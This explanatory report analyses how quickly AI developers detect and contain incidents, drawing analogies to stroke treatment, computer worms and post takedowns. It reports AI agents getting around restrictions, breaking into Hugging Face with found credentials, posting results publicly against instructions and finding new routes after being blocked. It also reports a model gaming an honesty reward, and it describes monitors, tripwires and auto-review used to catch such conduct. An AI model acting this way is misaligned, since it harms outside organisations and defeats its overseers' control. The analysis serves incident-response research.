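OpenAI had responded sooner to problems with another model. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work on one problem for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to the model and monitored its behavior. Earlier models tended to stop when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures it had seen into new tests, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can halt it. It then restored limited access.

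OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI did not give a date for the pause, but it had restored access "several weeks" earlier, so the pause almost certainly came before the breach.

Even this response was too late to prevent one small leak. OpenAI had told the model to post some results only on the company's internal messaging system. After about an hour of trying, the model also posted them on a public website where people were competing to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other competitors had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries credited the method, including one by Claude Opus 4.7. The harm was trivial because only a useful technique leaked.

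An early pause was easier here because the model had few users, OpenAI was watching for unexpected behaviour, and no customers would lose a product. The ExploitGym tests had no customers either, but they involved tens of thousands of agents and ran without the monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere. OpenAI later estimated that its newer monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

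In February 2026, Anthropic intervened even earlier, while it was still training Claude Mythos Preview. Staff noticed the model addressing notes to a reviewer who did not exist and adding needless caveats to gain a reward meant for honesty. The last known good version, from before the model learned these habits, was easy to identify. Staff rolled the model back to that version, losing three days of training, and changed the training tasks.

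### Harm in hours, recognition in days or months

The table compares how long the harmful activity lasted with how long the developer took to recognise it. For Hugging Face, recognition time runs from when agents first read data from its servers to when OpenAI found the connection.

| Incident | Length of the activity | Time to recognition by the developer | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 2.4 days | 9 days | Hugging Face cut off access |
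| Anthropic's incidents found in July | 10 to 34 hours of work per run | About 3 months for the earliest | The runs ended, in one case because the model stopped itself |
| Anthropic's January incident | Within the same range | About 7 months | The run ended |
| Philadelphia police tip | One message | About 2 months | Nothing left to stop |
| Long-running model's public post | About an hour of attempts, then one post | Soon after the post | OpenAI closed it |

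OpenAI took almost four times as long to recognise the Hugging Face intrusion as the agents spent inside the company's systems. Anthropic took roughly 60 times as long to recognise the earliest incidents in its July review as the longest run lasted. Neither developer's response ended the attack on the outside organisation.

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly acted sooner after discovering a problem than xAI did with Grok. xAI knew about the images and took 11 days to restrict the tool. Anthropic stopped its tests within a day of finding evidence, and OpenAI began shutting down ExploitGym within hours of the 19 July alert. The main exception was 27 June, when OpenAI's staff saw the activity and chose to let it continue without understanding how serious it was.

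Recognition was slow partly because nobody was in a position to complain. ChatGPT's users could see its flattery, and the women in Grok's images could see what people had done to their photographs, but organisations attacked by an agent may not notice, or may not know which developer to contact. Often only the developer has the full record, so it can't wait for outside reports.

These few cases may not be typical. Developers have little reason to publish incidents they stop within minutes, which would make responses look slower than they usually are. But undiscovered incidents, which have the longest delays, are missing too. The most serious cases also involved models running without their normal safeguards. Anthropic found that the cyber safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents, so agents in ordinary use may do less harm in the same number of hours.

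## Does the chance to limit an AI incident close as it does in stroke?

In stroke, the chance to help shrinks because the threatened tissue is finite and dies over hours. In some AI incidents, the amount of harm that can still be prevented shrinks in a similar way. Other incidents cause harm at the same rate for as long as the system stays on, so stopping them is still worthwhile weeks later, and a few do all their damage in a moment. How much harm an hour of delay allows depends on which of these is happening, and that can change during a single incident.

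### When acting stops being worth it

Let *N* be the total harm if the developer never responds, and *H*(*t*) the total harm if the developer contains the incident *t* hours after onset. Let *C* be the harm that the response itself does, for instance to people who were using the system safely and lose it. The benefit of containing the incident at time *t* is then:

*B*(*t*) = *N* − *H*(*t*) − *C*

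The window is open while *B*, the benefit of containment, is positive, and it closes when *B* reaches zero. If an incident would do 100 units of harm in total, and containing it would itself do the equivalent of 10, then containing it after 40 units have occurred has a benefit of 50. After 90 units, the benefit is zero.

Plotting *H* against *t* gives the harm curve. As long as *C* stays the same, the loss from waiting another hour is *H*(*t* + 1) − *H*(*t*), the curve's rise over that hour. All the quantities have to be in the same unit, which is difficult in practice because there is no agreed way to weigh an hour without an image tool against a faked nude photograph.

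Stroke researchers can estimate when the treatment window closes. Pearn, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning study of the effect of thrombolysis on outcome*, used the records of 168,347 stroke patients in England and Wales. They trained a model to predict how disabled each patient would be on leaving hospital. For patients who had received the drug, they then compared the predicted outcomes with and without it. The predicted benefit fell to zero 5 hours and 28 minutes after onset, somewhat earlier than the 6.3 hours estimated from the pooled trials. The patients were not randomised, and the researchers fitted their trend line only to people treated within five hours, so the estimated closing time is slightly outside the range of their data.

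Patients with severe strokes had more to gain from immediate treatment than those with milder ones, but their window closed sooner, after 5 hours and 14 minutes instead of 5 hours and 51. The closing time also depended on the outcome measured. The drug's typical effect on survival turned negative after about two and a half hours, but at that point the drug still improved the odds of recovering with little or no disability. An AI developer has the same difficulty if a shutdown protects one group of users and hurts another, because there is no single closing time until someone decides how much harm to each group counts.

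### Four shapes of harm curve

In the examples below, containing the incident causes 50 units of harm. Total harm cannot exceed 1,000 units, except in the constant-rate example, where harm has no limit.

| Harm curve | Example | Harm added in hour 1 | In hour 13 | In hour 25 | When containment stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off | Half of the remaining harm happens every 6 hours | 109 | 27 | 7 | After about 26 hours |
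| Constant rate | 40 units an hour | 40 | 40 | 40 | 75 minutes before the fault would have ended anyway |
| Feeds on itself, then saturates | Starts at 1 unit and at first doubles every 2 hours | 0.4 | 23 | 49 | After about 28 hours |
| Sudden step | All 1,000 units at once | 0 or 1,000 | 0 or 1,000 | 0 or 1,000 | When the step happens |

A curve that levels off is closest to the usual picture of a stroke. Each hour adds less harm than the one before, because less is left to lose. Cutting four hours from a response prevents 370 units of harm if the response used to take four hours, but only 37 if it used to take 24. The harm from a chatbot that gave out the wrong closing time for polling stations on election day would probably follow this curve, since fewer people would still be planning to vote as the day went on.

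When harm accumulates at a constant rate, each hour of delay adds as much as the last. The harm from the flattering ChatGPT update probably accumulated at a nearly constant rate once everyone had the update, as did the harm from Grok at the height of the image surge. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) reports an average of 190 sexualised images a minute, or about 11,400 for each hour of delay. A developer that is already two weeks late has as much reason to hurry as it had on the first day, and the window closes only if the harm is about to stop by itself.

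Harm that feeds on itself behaves differently. If it starts at one unit and doubles every two hours, it reaches 2<sup>*t*/2</sup> units after *t* hours. Containing it at hour 6 leaves 8 units, while containing it at hour 12 leaves 64, eight times as much. The last two hours add half of those 64 units. The result is also very sensitive to the growth rate. If the harm doubled every hour and a half, it would reach 256 units by hour 12.

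Growth of this kind slows when it begins to run out of people or machines to reach. With a limit of 1,000 units, the harm at hour 12 is about 60 units instead of 64. Harm grows fastest at around hour 20, when half the possible harm has happened and one hour adds about 86 units. After that, each hour adds less harm than the last, as in a stroke. Containment would achieve the most in the early hours, but those hours look almost harmless.

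When harm comes in a sudden step, nothing is lost until the step happens. An agent may have access to a company's only backup for a day and then delete it in a second. Since the developer seldom knows when the step will come, it has to think in probabilities. If each hour carries a one in ten chance of losing 1,000 units, the expected loss over the next hour is 100 units, and it stays at 100 for every hour until the loss occurs.

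Averaged over many incidents with steps at different times, the harm would form a smooth curve that levels off, roughly as the deaths of millions of separate cells form the curve in a stroke. A developer dealing with one incident can't rely on that average. The developer may also face several steps in a row, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, each with its own deadline.

### How quickly a worm had to be contained

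The best-studied case of self-feeding harm in computing is the worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. On 19 July 2001, the Code-Red worm began to attack web servers that ran Microsoft software with a known flaw. It infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours, and 2,000 a minute at its peak. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) worked out in *Internet Quarantine* how fast a defence would have had to react to stop it.

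They borrowed a standard model of infectious disease, in which every machine is either susceptible or infected. If *i* is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, it grows at this rate:

d*i*/d*t* = β*i*(1 − *i*)

Here β is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per unit of time. New infections are rare at the start, when few machines are spreading the worm, and at the end, when few are left to infect, so the total number of infected machines follows an S-shaped curve.

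Code-Red chose its targets at random from about 4.3 billion possible internet addresses, and in the simulations each infected machine tried ten a second. With 360,000 vulnerable machines, an infected machine would take about 20 minutes, on average, to reach one of them.

Moore and colleagues simulated two defences. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected. Content filtering blocks any message that contains the worm's code. They called a defence completely effective if the worm reached no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines within 24 hours in at least 95% of simulated outbreaks.

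To contain the worm, blacklisting had to start within 20 minutes of each infection. An infected machine takes about that long to find another it can infect, so a faster defence blocks most machines before they pass the worm on. With a slower one, new infections appear faster than old ones are blocked. The damage rose steeply between 20 and 30 minutes, and with a delay of two hours or more the worm reached every vulnerable machine. This is much closer to a real cut-off than anything in the stroke trials, where the benefit declines gradually through the 4.5-hour limit.

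Content filtering could wait up to two hours. The worm spread freely until the filter came on and then stopped completely, because the filter could block every copy using one description of the worm's code.

Faster worms left less time to respond. If a worm tried 100 addresses a second, defenders had to react within 3 minutes by blacklisting or 18 minutes by filtering to hold the infection to 10% of machines. At 1,000 addresses a second, they had to begin filtering within about two minutes. Moore and colleagues concluded that people could not respond in time and that the defence would have to be automatic.

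These limits describe a worm from 2001, so the minutes do not carry over to AI, but the difference between the two defences probably does. When X removed Grok's images and suspended accounts one at a time, it was doing something like blacklisting while the tool kept producing more images. Blocking the requests was closer to filtering, since one change could prevent a whole class of images. A developer that can act on the source of the harm has more time to respond than one that has to deal with each result separately.

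Filtering has this advantage only if the worm's code stays the same. If a worm rewrote itself for every machine, the filter would need a new description each time and would do no better than blacklisting. People who misuse a chatbot can reword their requests, and an agent can look for another route, so a filter against either may work well at first and then weaken as they adapt.

The worm simulations also show that a fast response fails if it has gaps. The limits above are for a response that includes every network. When only the 100 largest networks filtered traffic, covering about 99% of the routes between vulnerable machines, a worm ten times as fast as Code-Red still infected at least 18% of the machines, even if the networks reacted in less than a second. xAI left a much larger gap in January 2026, when outside testers found that Grok's website and app still produced sexual images after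 the company blocked them on X.

Averages can also mislead. After four hours without any defence, the simulated worm had infected 55% of machines on average, but a plan meant to cover 95 outbreaks out of 100 would have to allow for 80%. Some outbreaks spread faster because of a few lucky hits at the start. Moore and colleagues reasoned that a defence built for the average outbreak would regularly fail, so they designed for the bad ones. An AI developer that plans for its typical incident would have the same problem.

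### How quickly a harmful post has to come down

Social media posts spread with human help, and most fade without intervention. In *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, Schneider and Rizoiu (2023) estimated how much harm a platform prevents by removing a post after a given delay. They used a self-exciting process, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Here the events are posts, which prompt replies and reposts that can prompt more.

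Two quantities matter most. The potential harm, *n*\*, is the average number of further harmful posts that one harmful post directly causes. The half-life is the time it takes for half of those further posts to appear. If *n*\* is below 1, each generation is on average smaller than the last, and the chain dies out after an average of 1/(1 − *n*\*) posts, counting the original.

Removing every harmful post after a delay Δ lowers the number of direct follow-on posts from *n*\* to a smaller number, *n*\*<sub>Δ</sub>. The share of harmful posts avoided is:

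(*n*\* − *n*\*<sub>Δ</sub>) / (1 − *n*\*<sub>Δ</sub>)

The researchers fitted the model to Twitter posts from the second half of 2022, using 479,051 posts with the hashtag #climatescam and 278,899 with #americafirst or #americansfirst.

| | #climatescam | #americafirst and #americansfirst |
|---|---|---|
| Direct follow-on posts per post (*n*\*) | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Half-life | 7.5 minutes | 14 minutes |
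| Harmful posts avoided by removal at 24 hours | 29% | 13% |
| Latest removal that avoids 20% | More than 24 hours | 2.2 hours |

Even with half-lives this short, removing a post after a day still helps because the responses have a long tail. About 14% of the direct responses to a typical #climatescam post arrive after the first 24 hours, and preventing one also prevents the responses it would have drawn. A chain that would have reached four posts stops at 2.8 on average.

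Most of the opportunity is nevertheless at the beginning. Removing a #climatescam post instantly would prevent 75% of the chain, and the other 25% is the original post. The same equations give about 47% for removal after an hour, 29% after a day and 26% after two days. The first hour of delay therefore reduces the preventable share more than the next 23 hours combined, and the second day reduces it very little. The harm curve of a published post levels off as a stroke's does, but faster.

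The more contagious topic, #climatescam, leaves more time to reach a 20% cut because the target is a percentage. Its longer chains contain more avoidable posts, so late removal can still achieve that cut. But delaying removal from 2.2 to 24 hours adds about 0.5 harmful posts to each #climatescam chain, compared with 0.1 on the other topic. A developer that set its deadlines by percentages alone could therefore give the most time to the incidents where waiting does the most harm.

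Schneider and Rizoiu did not test removal experimentally. They assumed that harmful and harmless posts on a topic spread alike, and that the platform would find every harmful descendant and remove it after the same delay. Real platforms miss some harmful posts, which would make removal less effective than the table suggests.

A newer simulation gives longer limits. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) modelled the spread of illegal posts among 10,006 accounts in a follower network taken from Twitter. When the average post came down in under nine hours, people saw 95 to 100% less illegal content than they would have without removal. With an average delay of one day, they saw only about 60% less, and beyond 46 days removal made almost no difference to how much illegal content was in circulation.

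The two studies differ partly because they count different things. Schneider and Rizoiu count the posts that a harmful post provokes, which can remain after it is removed. Truong and colleagues count how often people see illegal content, and in their model removing a post deletes it from everyone's feed at once. Both find that the largest losses come early, but the length of the window depends on which harm one wants to prevent.

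Actual delays were often far outside it. From records that platforms filed with the European Commission for 2024, Truong and colleagues estimated average delays, counted from when the material was posted, of 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. Platforms report that they usually act within 24 hours of a complaint, so most of the delay probably comes before anyone has flagged the post. In the agent incidents of 2026, too, most of the delay came before anyone noticed the problem.

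For an AI image tool, these results apply to each picture separately. An image that has been up for a day has probably reached most of the people who will ever see it, so deleting it then achieves little. Switching off the tool that same day still prevents every picture it would have made afterwards. The window for stopping new images can therefore stay open long after the window for removing old ones has mostly closed.

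### Harm that continues after containment

Copies, stolen access and bad decisions can go on harming people after the system has stopped, so *H*(*t*) has to include this residual harm. Counting only the harm done before containment makes a late response look better than it was.

Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still publicly available in posts on 15 January 2026, the day after X announced its block. If the same share held for all of the estimated 23,338 such images, about 6,700 were still up. Engadget adds that even after a post was removed, anyone with the picture's direct address could still open it.

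Some of the material stayed online much longer. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes a WIRED investigation, which in June found sexualised fakes of prominent women on Grok's own site. xAI took down the links the reporters had found. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) covers the same investigation and notes that guides to getting around xAI's restrictions were circulating publicly. Some of the pictures may therefore have been new, in which case the original harm had never fully stopped.

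In September, *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that The New York Times had found people still sharing child sexual abuse material on X, including files that authorities had previously flagged. Much of that material may have been unrelated to Grok, but the flagged files show that identifying a file once does not guarantee that it will stay down. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection also found that Grok had enabled users to make such material. The developer bears some of the lasting cost too. Clubic reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market listing filing.

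A stolen password or access key remains dangerous until its owner replaces it, however quickly the developer stops the agent that took it. Replacing it ends the threat from that key, but does nothing about files the thief has already copied or other accounts the thief has opened with it. OpenAI learned this in July 2026, when one of its models was regaining administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. The key's owner therefore has a separate window for limiting the harm, which starts at the theft and may close before the developer notices anything.

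Published model weights are the extreme case. Paul Roetzer, chief executive of Marketing AI Institute, contrasts the flattering version of GPT-4o with an open model in the institute's *OpenAI’s Personality Problem*, saying of open models that "you can't roll these things back". The chance to prevent every harmful use ends with the first download, so the developer's best opportunity comes before release, which corresponds to the time before a stroke begins.

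### Damage that a developer can undo

Developers can completely reverse faults at the other end of the range. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview and resumed from a checkpoint, one of the copies of a model saved at intervals during training, that predated the unwanted behavior.

Anthropic could restore its model exactly, losing three days of computing and staff time, whereas no treatment can restore a stroke patient's brain to its condition before the stroke. Delay still mattered because it raised the cost of the response, *C*, by a day of training for every day the problem went unnoticed. If staff had spotted the habits after three weeks, they would have had to discard three weeks of work or accept a model that had learned to cheat. Developers are presumably more tempted to keep a faulty model when they have put more work into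 it.

Anthropic says it did not detect the same kind of cheating in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training. In the spring of 2026, its teams were building new training tasks faster than reviewers could check them. The company froze changes to these tasks for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using.

To see what such flaws can do if nobody removes them, Anthropic trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that it could cheat on. In simulations, the model would break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems to score well. Anthropic suspects that flaws it had failed to remove contributed to the real break-ins it disclosed in July. The February rollback fully undid one set of bad habits, but it could not fix problems that nobody had found.

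A developer can fully reverse an incident only while its consequences stay inside the developer's own systems. They usually spread further once a model is released, but an agent that can reach the internet can cause outside effects during a test. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o restored the old chatbot as exactly as Anthropic's rollback restored the old checkpoint, but it could not undo anything users had already done with the flattering version's encouragement.

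### Many people instead of one patient

Clot-dissolving drugs can help a stroke patient walk again or cause a fatal bleed, so the same person receives both the benefit and the risk of treatment. When a developer switches off an AI system, the people protected are often not the ones who lose the service. Every restriction on Grok benefited the women in its pictures, but burdened the company and the users who wanted to edit images. Even if *B*(*t*) is clearly positive in total, those who would lose out may resist, and they may include whoever makes the decision.

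When an AI incident has many victims, the harm also starts at different times for different people. Someone whose photograph first attracts attention in the third week has lost nothing yet, so intervening then is still early for that person. A day's delay in treating a stroke leaves less of the patient's brain to save, whereas a developer that responds a day late has failed the people already harmed but can still fully protect everyone else.

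The loss from an AI incident may also have no fixed limit. A blocked artery supplies a limited amount of tissue, and Code-Red ran out of vulnerable machines after infecting about 360,000. The number of people an AI system can harm is rarely known in advance and can grow during the incident, as it did when Elon Musk's post drew new users to Grok's image editing. Without an estimate of this number, *N*, the developer cannot calculate when the window closes.

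A developer can compare the harm expected in the next hour with the harm of being offline for that hour. This is enough to decide whether a pause is worthwhile if harm accrues at a constant rate, but it is badly misleading if the harm feeds on itself. In the example where harm doubles every two hours and levels off at 1,000 units, the hour after hour 6 adds only about 3 units, but containment at hour 6 prevents more than 990. A developer that waited for the hourly harm to look serious would lose much of its chance to limit the total.

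### Causes that adapt or come back

Patients can have a second stroke after a successful thrombectomy, but the disease does not adapt to the procedure. People and AI agents do learn from being blocked. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet by a new route less than two days after responders had closed the old one, and Grok's users wrote each other guides to getting around restrictions.

Even a cause that cannot adapt may return if the weakness behind it remains. Moore and colleagues report that it took 16 days for most machines to be fixed against the flaw that the Code-Red worm had used, and that thousands still had the flaw six weeks later. Any of those machines could be infected again.

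The harm curve assumes that containment lasts. If it does not, the benefit of acting is smaller than *B*(*t*) suggests, and how much smaller depends on what the developer does with the time. Suppose a shutdown halts the doubling harm for six hours, after which the harm resumes from where it stopped. The rest of the curve shifts six hours later, and the total harm is the same. Moore and colleagues valued containment largely because it gives engineers time to develop and install a proper repair. The pause may prevent nearly all the remaining harm if engineers use it to remove the cause, but it prevents none if they only restart the system.

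## How could a developer measure its own window?

A developer has some records that stroke researchers lack. It can often reconstruct what its system produced hour by hour, and sometimes rerun the version that went wrong. To estimate its window, it has to decide what counts as harm, date the stages of its response and work out how the harm built up. The last and hardest step is to estimate how much harm an earlier response would have prevented, because that response never happened.

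### Choosing a unit of harm

For an image tool, a developer could count sexualised images, sexualised images of people who did not consent, or the people in those images. It also has to be sure its count is complete. In the Grok case, Fortune (2026) reports that 85% of the images in Genevieve Oh's 24-hour count were sexualised, compared with the 65% found by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). Yet she found only about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, while the CCDH's average was 11,400.

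If 6,700 images were 85% of Oh's total, she counted about 7,900 images an hour. The total that Conger and colleagues used works out to about 20,000 an hour. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from how many images each analysis captured, because a narrower definition of "sexualised" would have lowered Oh's percentage, and hers was higher.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) used a stricter unit in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. They checked each user's request, compared the original picture with Grok's version, and counted a case only if the user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had produced it. This excludes cases where the person was already wearing a bikini in the original photograph. Applying such a rule takes outside researchers a lot of work, but xAI already had the requests, the originals and the results.

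A developer may also want to count both the images and the people in them, because a hundred pictures of one woman and one picture each of a hundred women are different harms, even though the number of images is the same. For agents, the number of outside accounts or servers they enter is a better unit than the number of actions they take, since most of the actions in the Hugging Face intrusion failed.

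The developer should choose its units before an incident, because staff who choose afterwards may be tempted to pick the count that makes their response look best. A rough count produced within an hour is enough to guide the response, and a stricter one can follow.

### Dating each stage

OpenAI's published timeline for July 2026 is unusually detailed, but it does not show when anyone recognised the problem on 19 July or decided to stop the tests. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which step took most of the five and a half hours between the alert and the shutdown. A developer should log the times of the alert, the recognition and the decision separately, because a slow decision needs a different remedy from a slow alert.

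Dating the onset takes more judgement. The same timeline and the report around it offer several candidates:

| Possible onset | Date in 2026 | Time until the alert on 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Agents leave their first known file on an internal software service | 20 April | 90 days |
| An agent uses a Hugging Face user's credential that it found online | 13 May | 67 days |
| Agents gain administrator access to the internal service | 26 June | 23 days |
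| Agents run code in someone else's application on Modal, a cloud platform | 9 July | 10 days |
| Agents read confidential data from a Hugging Face server | 11 July | 8 days |

The onset date depends on what the developer counts as harm. If OpenAI counts only its agents' break-ins to Hugging Face servers, the onset is 11 July. If it counts break-ins to any outside system, the onset is 9 July. If it counts any unauthorised use of another person's account, the onset is 13 May at the latest. The file on 20 April harmed nobody, so it is better described as an early warning than as the onset.

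Early warnings are worth recording, but they are a poor starting point for measuring delay. Investigators who search longer tend to find earlier warnings, so a developer that investigated thoroughly would appear to have responded more slowly than one that barely looked.

### When nobody knows the onset

Doctors who do not know when a stroke began count from when the patient was last known well. A developer can similarly place the start of a harm between the last use of a known good version and the first confirmed harm. If a chatbot passes a test on 1 March, a user has a harmful conversation on 11 March, and staff recognise the problem on 13 March, detection took between 2 and 12 days.

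Doctors use the earlier limit when deciding on treatment so that they don't assume a stroke is more recent than it is. A developer studying a past incident should keep both limits. It needs the earlier one to know how far back to look for people who may have been harmed, and the later one to calculate the shorter delay that it can prove.

A version is "known good" only for faults that someone has tested for. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, so the earlier version's test results could not show that it was free of the problem. Once a developer has a suitable test, it can run that test on archived versions. If the fault first appeared in one of 16 versions and remained in all later ones, staff can find that version in four tests by repeatedly testing one near the middle and discarding the half that cannot contain the change. A doctor cannot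 scan a patient's brain as it was hours earlier, so AI incidents are easier to date than strokes in this respect.

Retesting helps less if the system stays the same but people start using it differently. The @Grok account gained image editing in about April 2025, long before the December surge. xAI would have to sample old requests and images from successive days to find out when the misuse began. Outsiders know only that it had begun by May.

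### The cost of an hour's delay

A developer can begin to draw the harm curve once it has a unit and a set of dates. The Independent reported an average of around 190 sexualised images a minute for Grok, which comes to roughly 11,400 for each hour of delay.

That calculation assumes a steady rate, but Grok's output rose sharply. From 22 to 30 December, it made about 35,000 images a day. If 65% were sexualised, as in a slightly later CCDH sample, that is about 940 sexualised images an hour. The same calculation gives about 13,200 an hour from 31 December to 8 January, and about 16,000 an hour at the peak. The average is therefore twelve times the early rate and lower than the later one.

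If the rate of harm is rising, an hour's delay also adds more harm than occurs during that hour. Suppose a message about the problem had gone unread for an hour on 28 December, delaying every later step by an hour. The tool would then have stayed unrestricted for an extra hour on 8 January. At the later average rate, Grok would have made about 13,200 more sexualised images in that extra hour, although it made fewer than 1,000 during the hour the message went unread. A developer estimating the harm from slow detection should therefore use the rate at containment.

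### The half-harm time

A developer can summarise a harm curve by its half-harm time, the time after onset by which half of the eventual harm has occurred, and compare this with its response time. If an incident eventually harms 1,000 people and the 500th is harmed six hours after onset, the half-harm time is six hours. If harm slows down as it does in a stroke, a developer with this half-harm time gains little by cutting its response time from three days to two, because most of the harm has already happened by then.

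Here, too, an average rate can mislead. Grok made about 4.7 million images in the 18 days from 22 December to 8 January. By the end of 30 December it had made only 7% of them, whereas at a constant rate it would have made half. If it made the rest at a steady rate over the remaining nine days, it reached the halfway point early on 4 January, a week after X and xAI learned of the problem. Restricting the tool at any time during that week could still have prevented more than half of the images.

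This figure is provisional because the harm did not end on 8 January. Fontana and colleagues collected a roughly random sample of public Grok conversations from 19 February to 27 March 2026. Of about 50,000 conversations in which Grok made an image, around 3% produced a sexualised picture of a real person without their consent, and such cases continued throughout the period. These results can't be scaled up and added to the January figures, because the researchers don't know how many images Grok made in total and used a stricter definition.

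Any later harm moves the half-harm time later, but it would move past 8 January only if the later images outnumbered all the earlier ones. Public data cannot rule this out, because nobody outside the company has counted the images people made privately on Grok's website and app.

Quick containment also shortens the half-harm time, because it cuts off later harm and half of the smaller total occurs sooner. Differences in half-harm time between incidents therefore partly reflect the developer's own responses. To find the window, the developer needs to estimate how the harm would have continued without a response. If it would have continued at a constant rate indefinitely, there is no eventual total and so no half-harm time, and the hourly rate is a better summary.

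### Comparing groups that get a fix at different times

Stroke trials could estimate the benefit of treatment because some patients did not receive it. A developer can sometimes make a similar comparison by releasing a fix in stages, as companies often do with updates, first to a small group of users and then to larger groups. If the developer randomizes the order, the groups still waiting serve as controls for those that already have the fix.

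Suppose a fix reaches one group at noon and another at 6 p.m. Between those times, the chatbot encourages self-harm in 2 of every 10,000 conversations with the first group and 10 of every 10,000 with the second. The six-hour delay accounts for about 8 harmful conversations per 10,000. This comparison measures the effect of delay directly, which the stroke trials could not do.

A developer should not delay a fix to run an experiment. But the GPT-4o rollback took about 24 hours anyway, and a rollback like that need not take longer if users receive it in random order.

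A developer can also use a staged release to measure how fast harm begins to accumulate, by comparing people who have the new version with people who still have the old one. OpenAI made such a comparison before it released the flattering update, but looked at whether users liked the answers. To estimate harm, it would have had to compare how often each version encouraged a false belief or a reckless decision.

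The method works poorly if harm spreads between groups. If X had removed image editing from half of its users, the other half could still have made pictures of people in the first half. The company would have counted fewer harmful requests from the first half, but those users might have been no safer.

### Rehearsing with planted faults

A developer can also plant a harmless fault and time how long its staff take to find and contain it. For example, engineers could make a test chatbot start giving a particular wrong answer, or have a program imitate an agent trying to leave its test environment. Because the engineers choose when the fault begins, its onset is certain.

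Rehearsals also show how many faults staff miss. Suppose a developer plants 20 faults and staff find 12, with a median delay of three hours. That median leaves out the eight faults they missed. Across all 20, the median falls between the tenth and eleventh fastest detections, which are among the slowest of the 12. If staff had found fewer than ten, the developer could say only that the median was longer than the exercise.

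OpenAI is adding automated programs that regularly test whether the controls in its research network work. It is also adding tripwires, decoys that set off an alarm when an agent touches them. These tests mainly measure detection. A full rehearsal should also include deciding whether to stop the run, since responders saw much of the suspicious activity on 27 June and advised that the run could continue.

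Rehearsals are likely to make a developer look quicker than it would be in an unfamiliar incident. Staff may respond faster if they suspect a drill, and engineers tend to plant faults they already know about.

### Replaying old logs

After an incident, a developer can run a new detector on the old records to see when it would have raised an alarm. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The monitoring checks the agents' reasoning and actions for signs such as deception or attempts to get around security.

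The exact gain depends on which event counts as the start of the breach. If it was the agents' first reading of confidential data, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, the page would have come before the agents found the 14 Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July. If OpenAI was counting from the agents' first command on a Hugging Face server, at 16:07 that day, the page might have come several hours after they found the credentials. Either way, responders would have had time to stop the runs before the intrusion if they had acted as quickly as they did on 19 July.

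But an earlier alert prevents nothing if staff dismiss it, as they dismissed the warning on 27 June. A replay estimates when the alarm would have sounded, but the developer still has to estimate how people would have responded. Rehearsals could provide that estimate.

The replay also benefits from hindsight. OpenAI revised and expanded its monitoring after the incident, and says it used hindsight to get better at finding this type of behaviour when reviewing old transcripts. A detector built by people who know what happened is likely to catch the same thing again. The replay is therefore good evidence that the records contained usable warning signs, but weaker evidence of how soon the monitor would detect something new.

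A fairer test is to stop changing the detector and then run it on incidents its builders have not studied. The developer should also run it on ordinary logs to count false alarms, because a detector that paged staff about every test would also have caught the Hugging Face intrusion. If a developer runs 1,000 tests a day and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, staff will receive ten false alarms a day and may start to ignore its alerts.

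OpenAI also replayed some of the agents' work through its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before an agent can carry them out. In preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. But an agent whose action is blocked may try another route, and no one can tell from the old log whether that route would have worked. A replay therefore becomes less reliable after the first point where the new system would have intervened.

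### Biases in a developer's own records

Comparing past incidents that a developer contained quickly with ones that it contained slowly could easily make fast responses look harmful, because severe incidents tend to get faster responses. Suppose staff contain serious incidents within two hours, by which time each has harmed 500 people, and take two days to contain minor ones, which harm 50 people each. The records would then show ten times as much harm per incident where staff responded faster.

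Comparing incidents of similar severity helps, as long as staff rate severity by what they knew at detection. If they rate it by the final harm, a dangerous incident that they contained quickly will look minor, and the data won't show the benefit of responding quickly.

Undetected incidents are missing from a developer's records. This makes recent performance look especially good, because an incident that began a month ago can be in the records only if someone found it within a month. For example, Anthropic's count at the end of July 2026 left out the January incident that it found in August. A developer should recalculate the delays for each period after the same length of time, perhaps a year, to include late discoveries.

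### What public databases record

Few developers will have enough serious incidents of their own to estimate a harm curve, so they may turn to public databases. These databases are useful for finding cases but contain little information about timing.

The AI Incident Database stores the date of each incident and the dates when its source reports were published and downloaded. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to use the date of the harmful event, or the date when harm first occurred, if they can establish either. Otherwise, editors may use the date of a lawsuit, an investigation or the first public report, with the publication date of their main source as a last resort. Editors may add notes about later developments, but the guide describes no separate field for detection or containment.

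A single date may also cover many separate harms. Hoffmann points out that some entries follow press accounts that combine several related incidents into one story.

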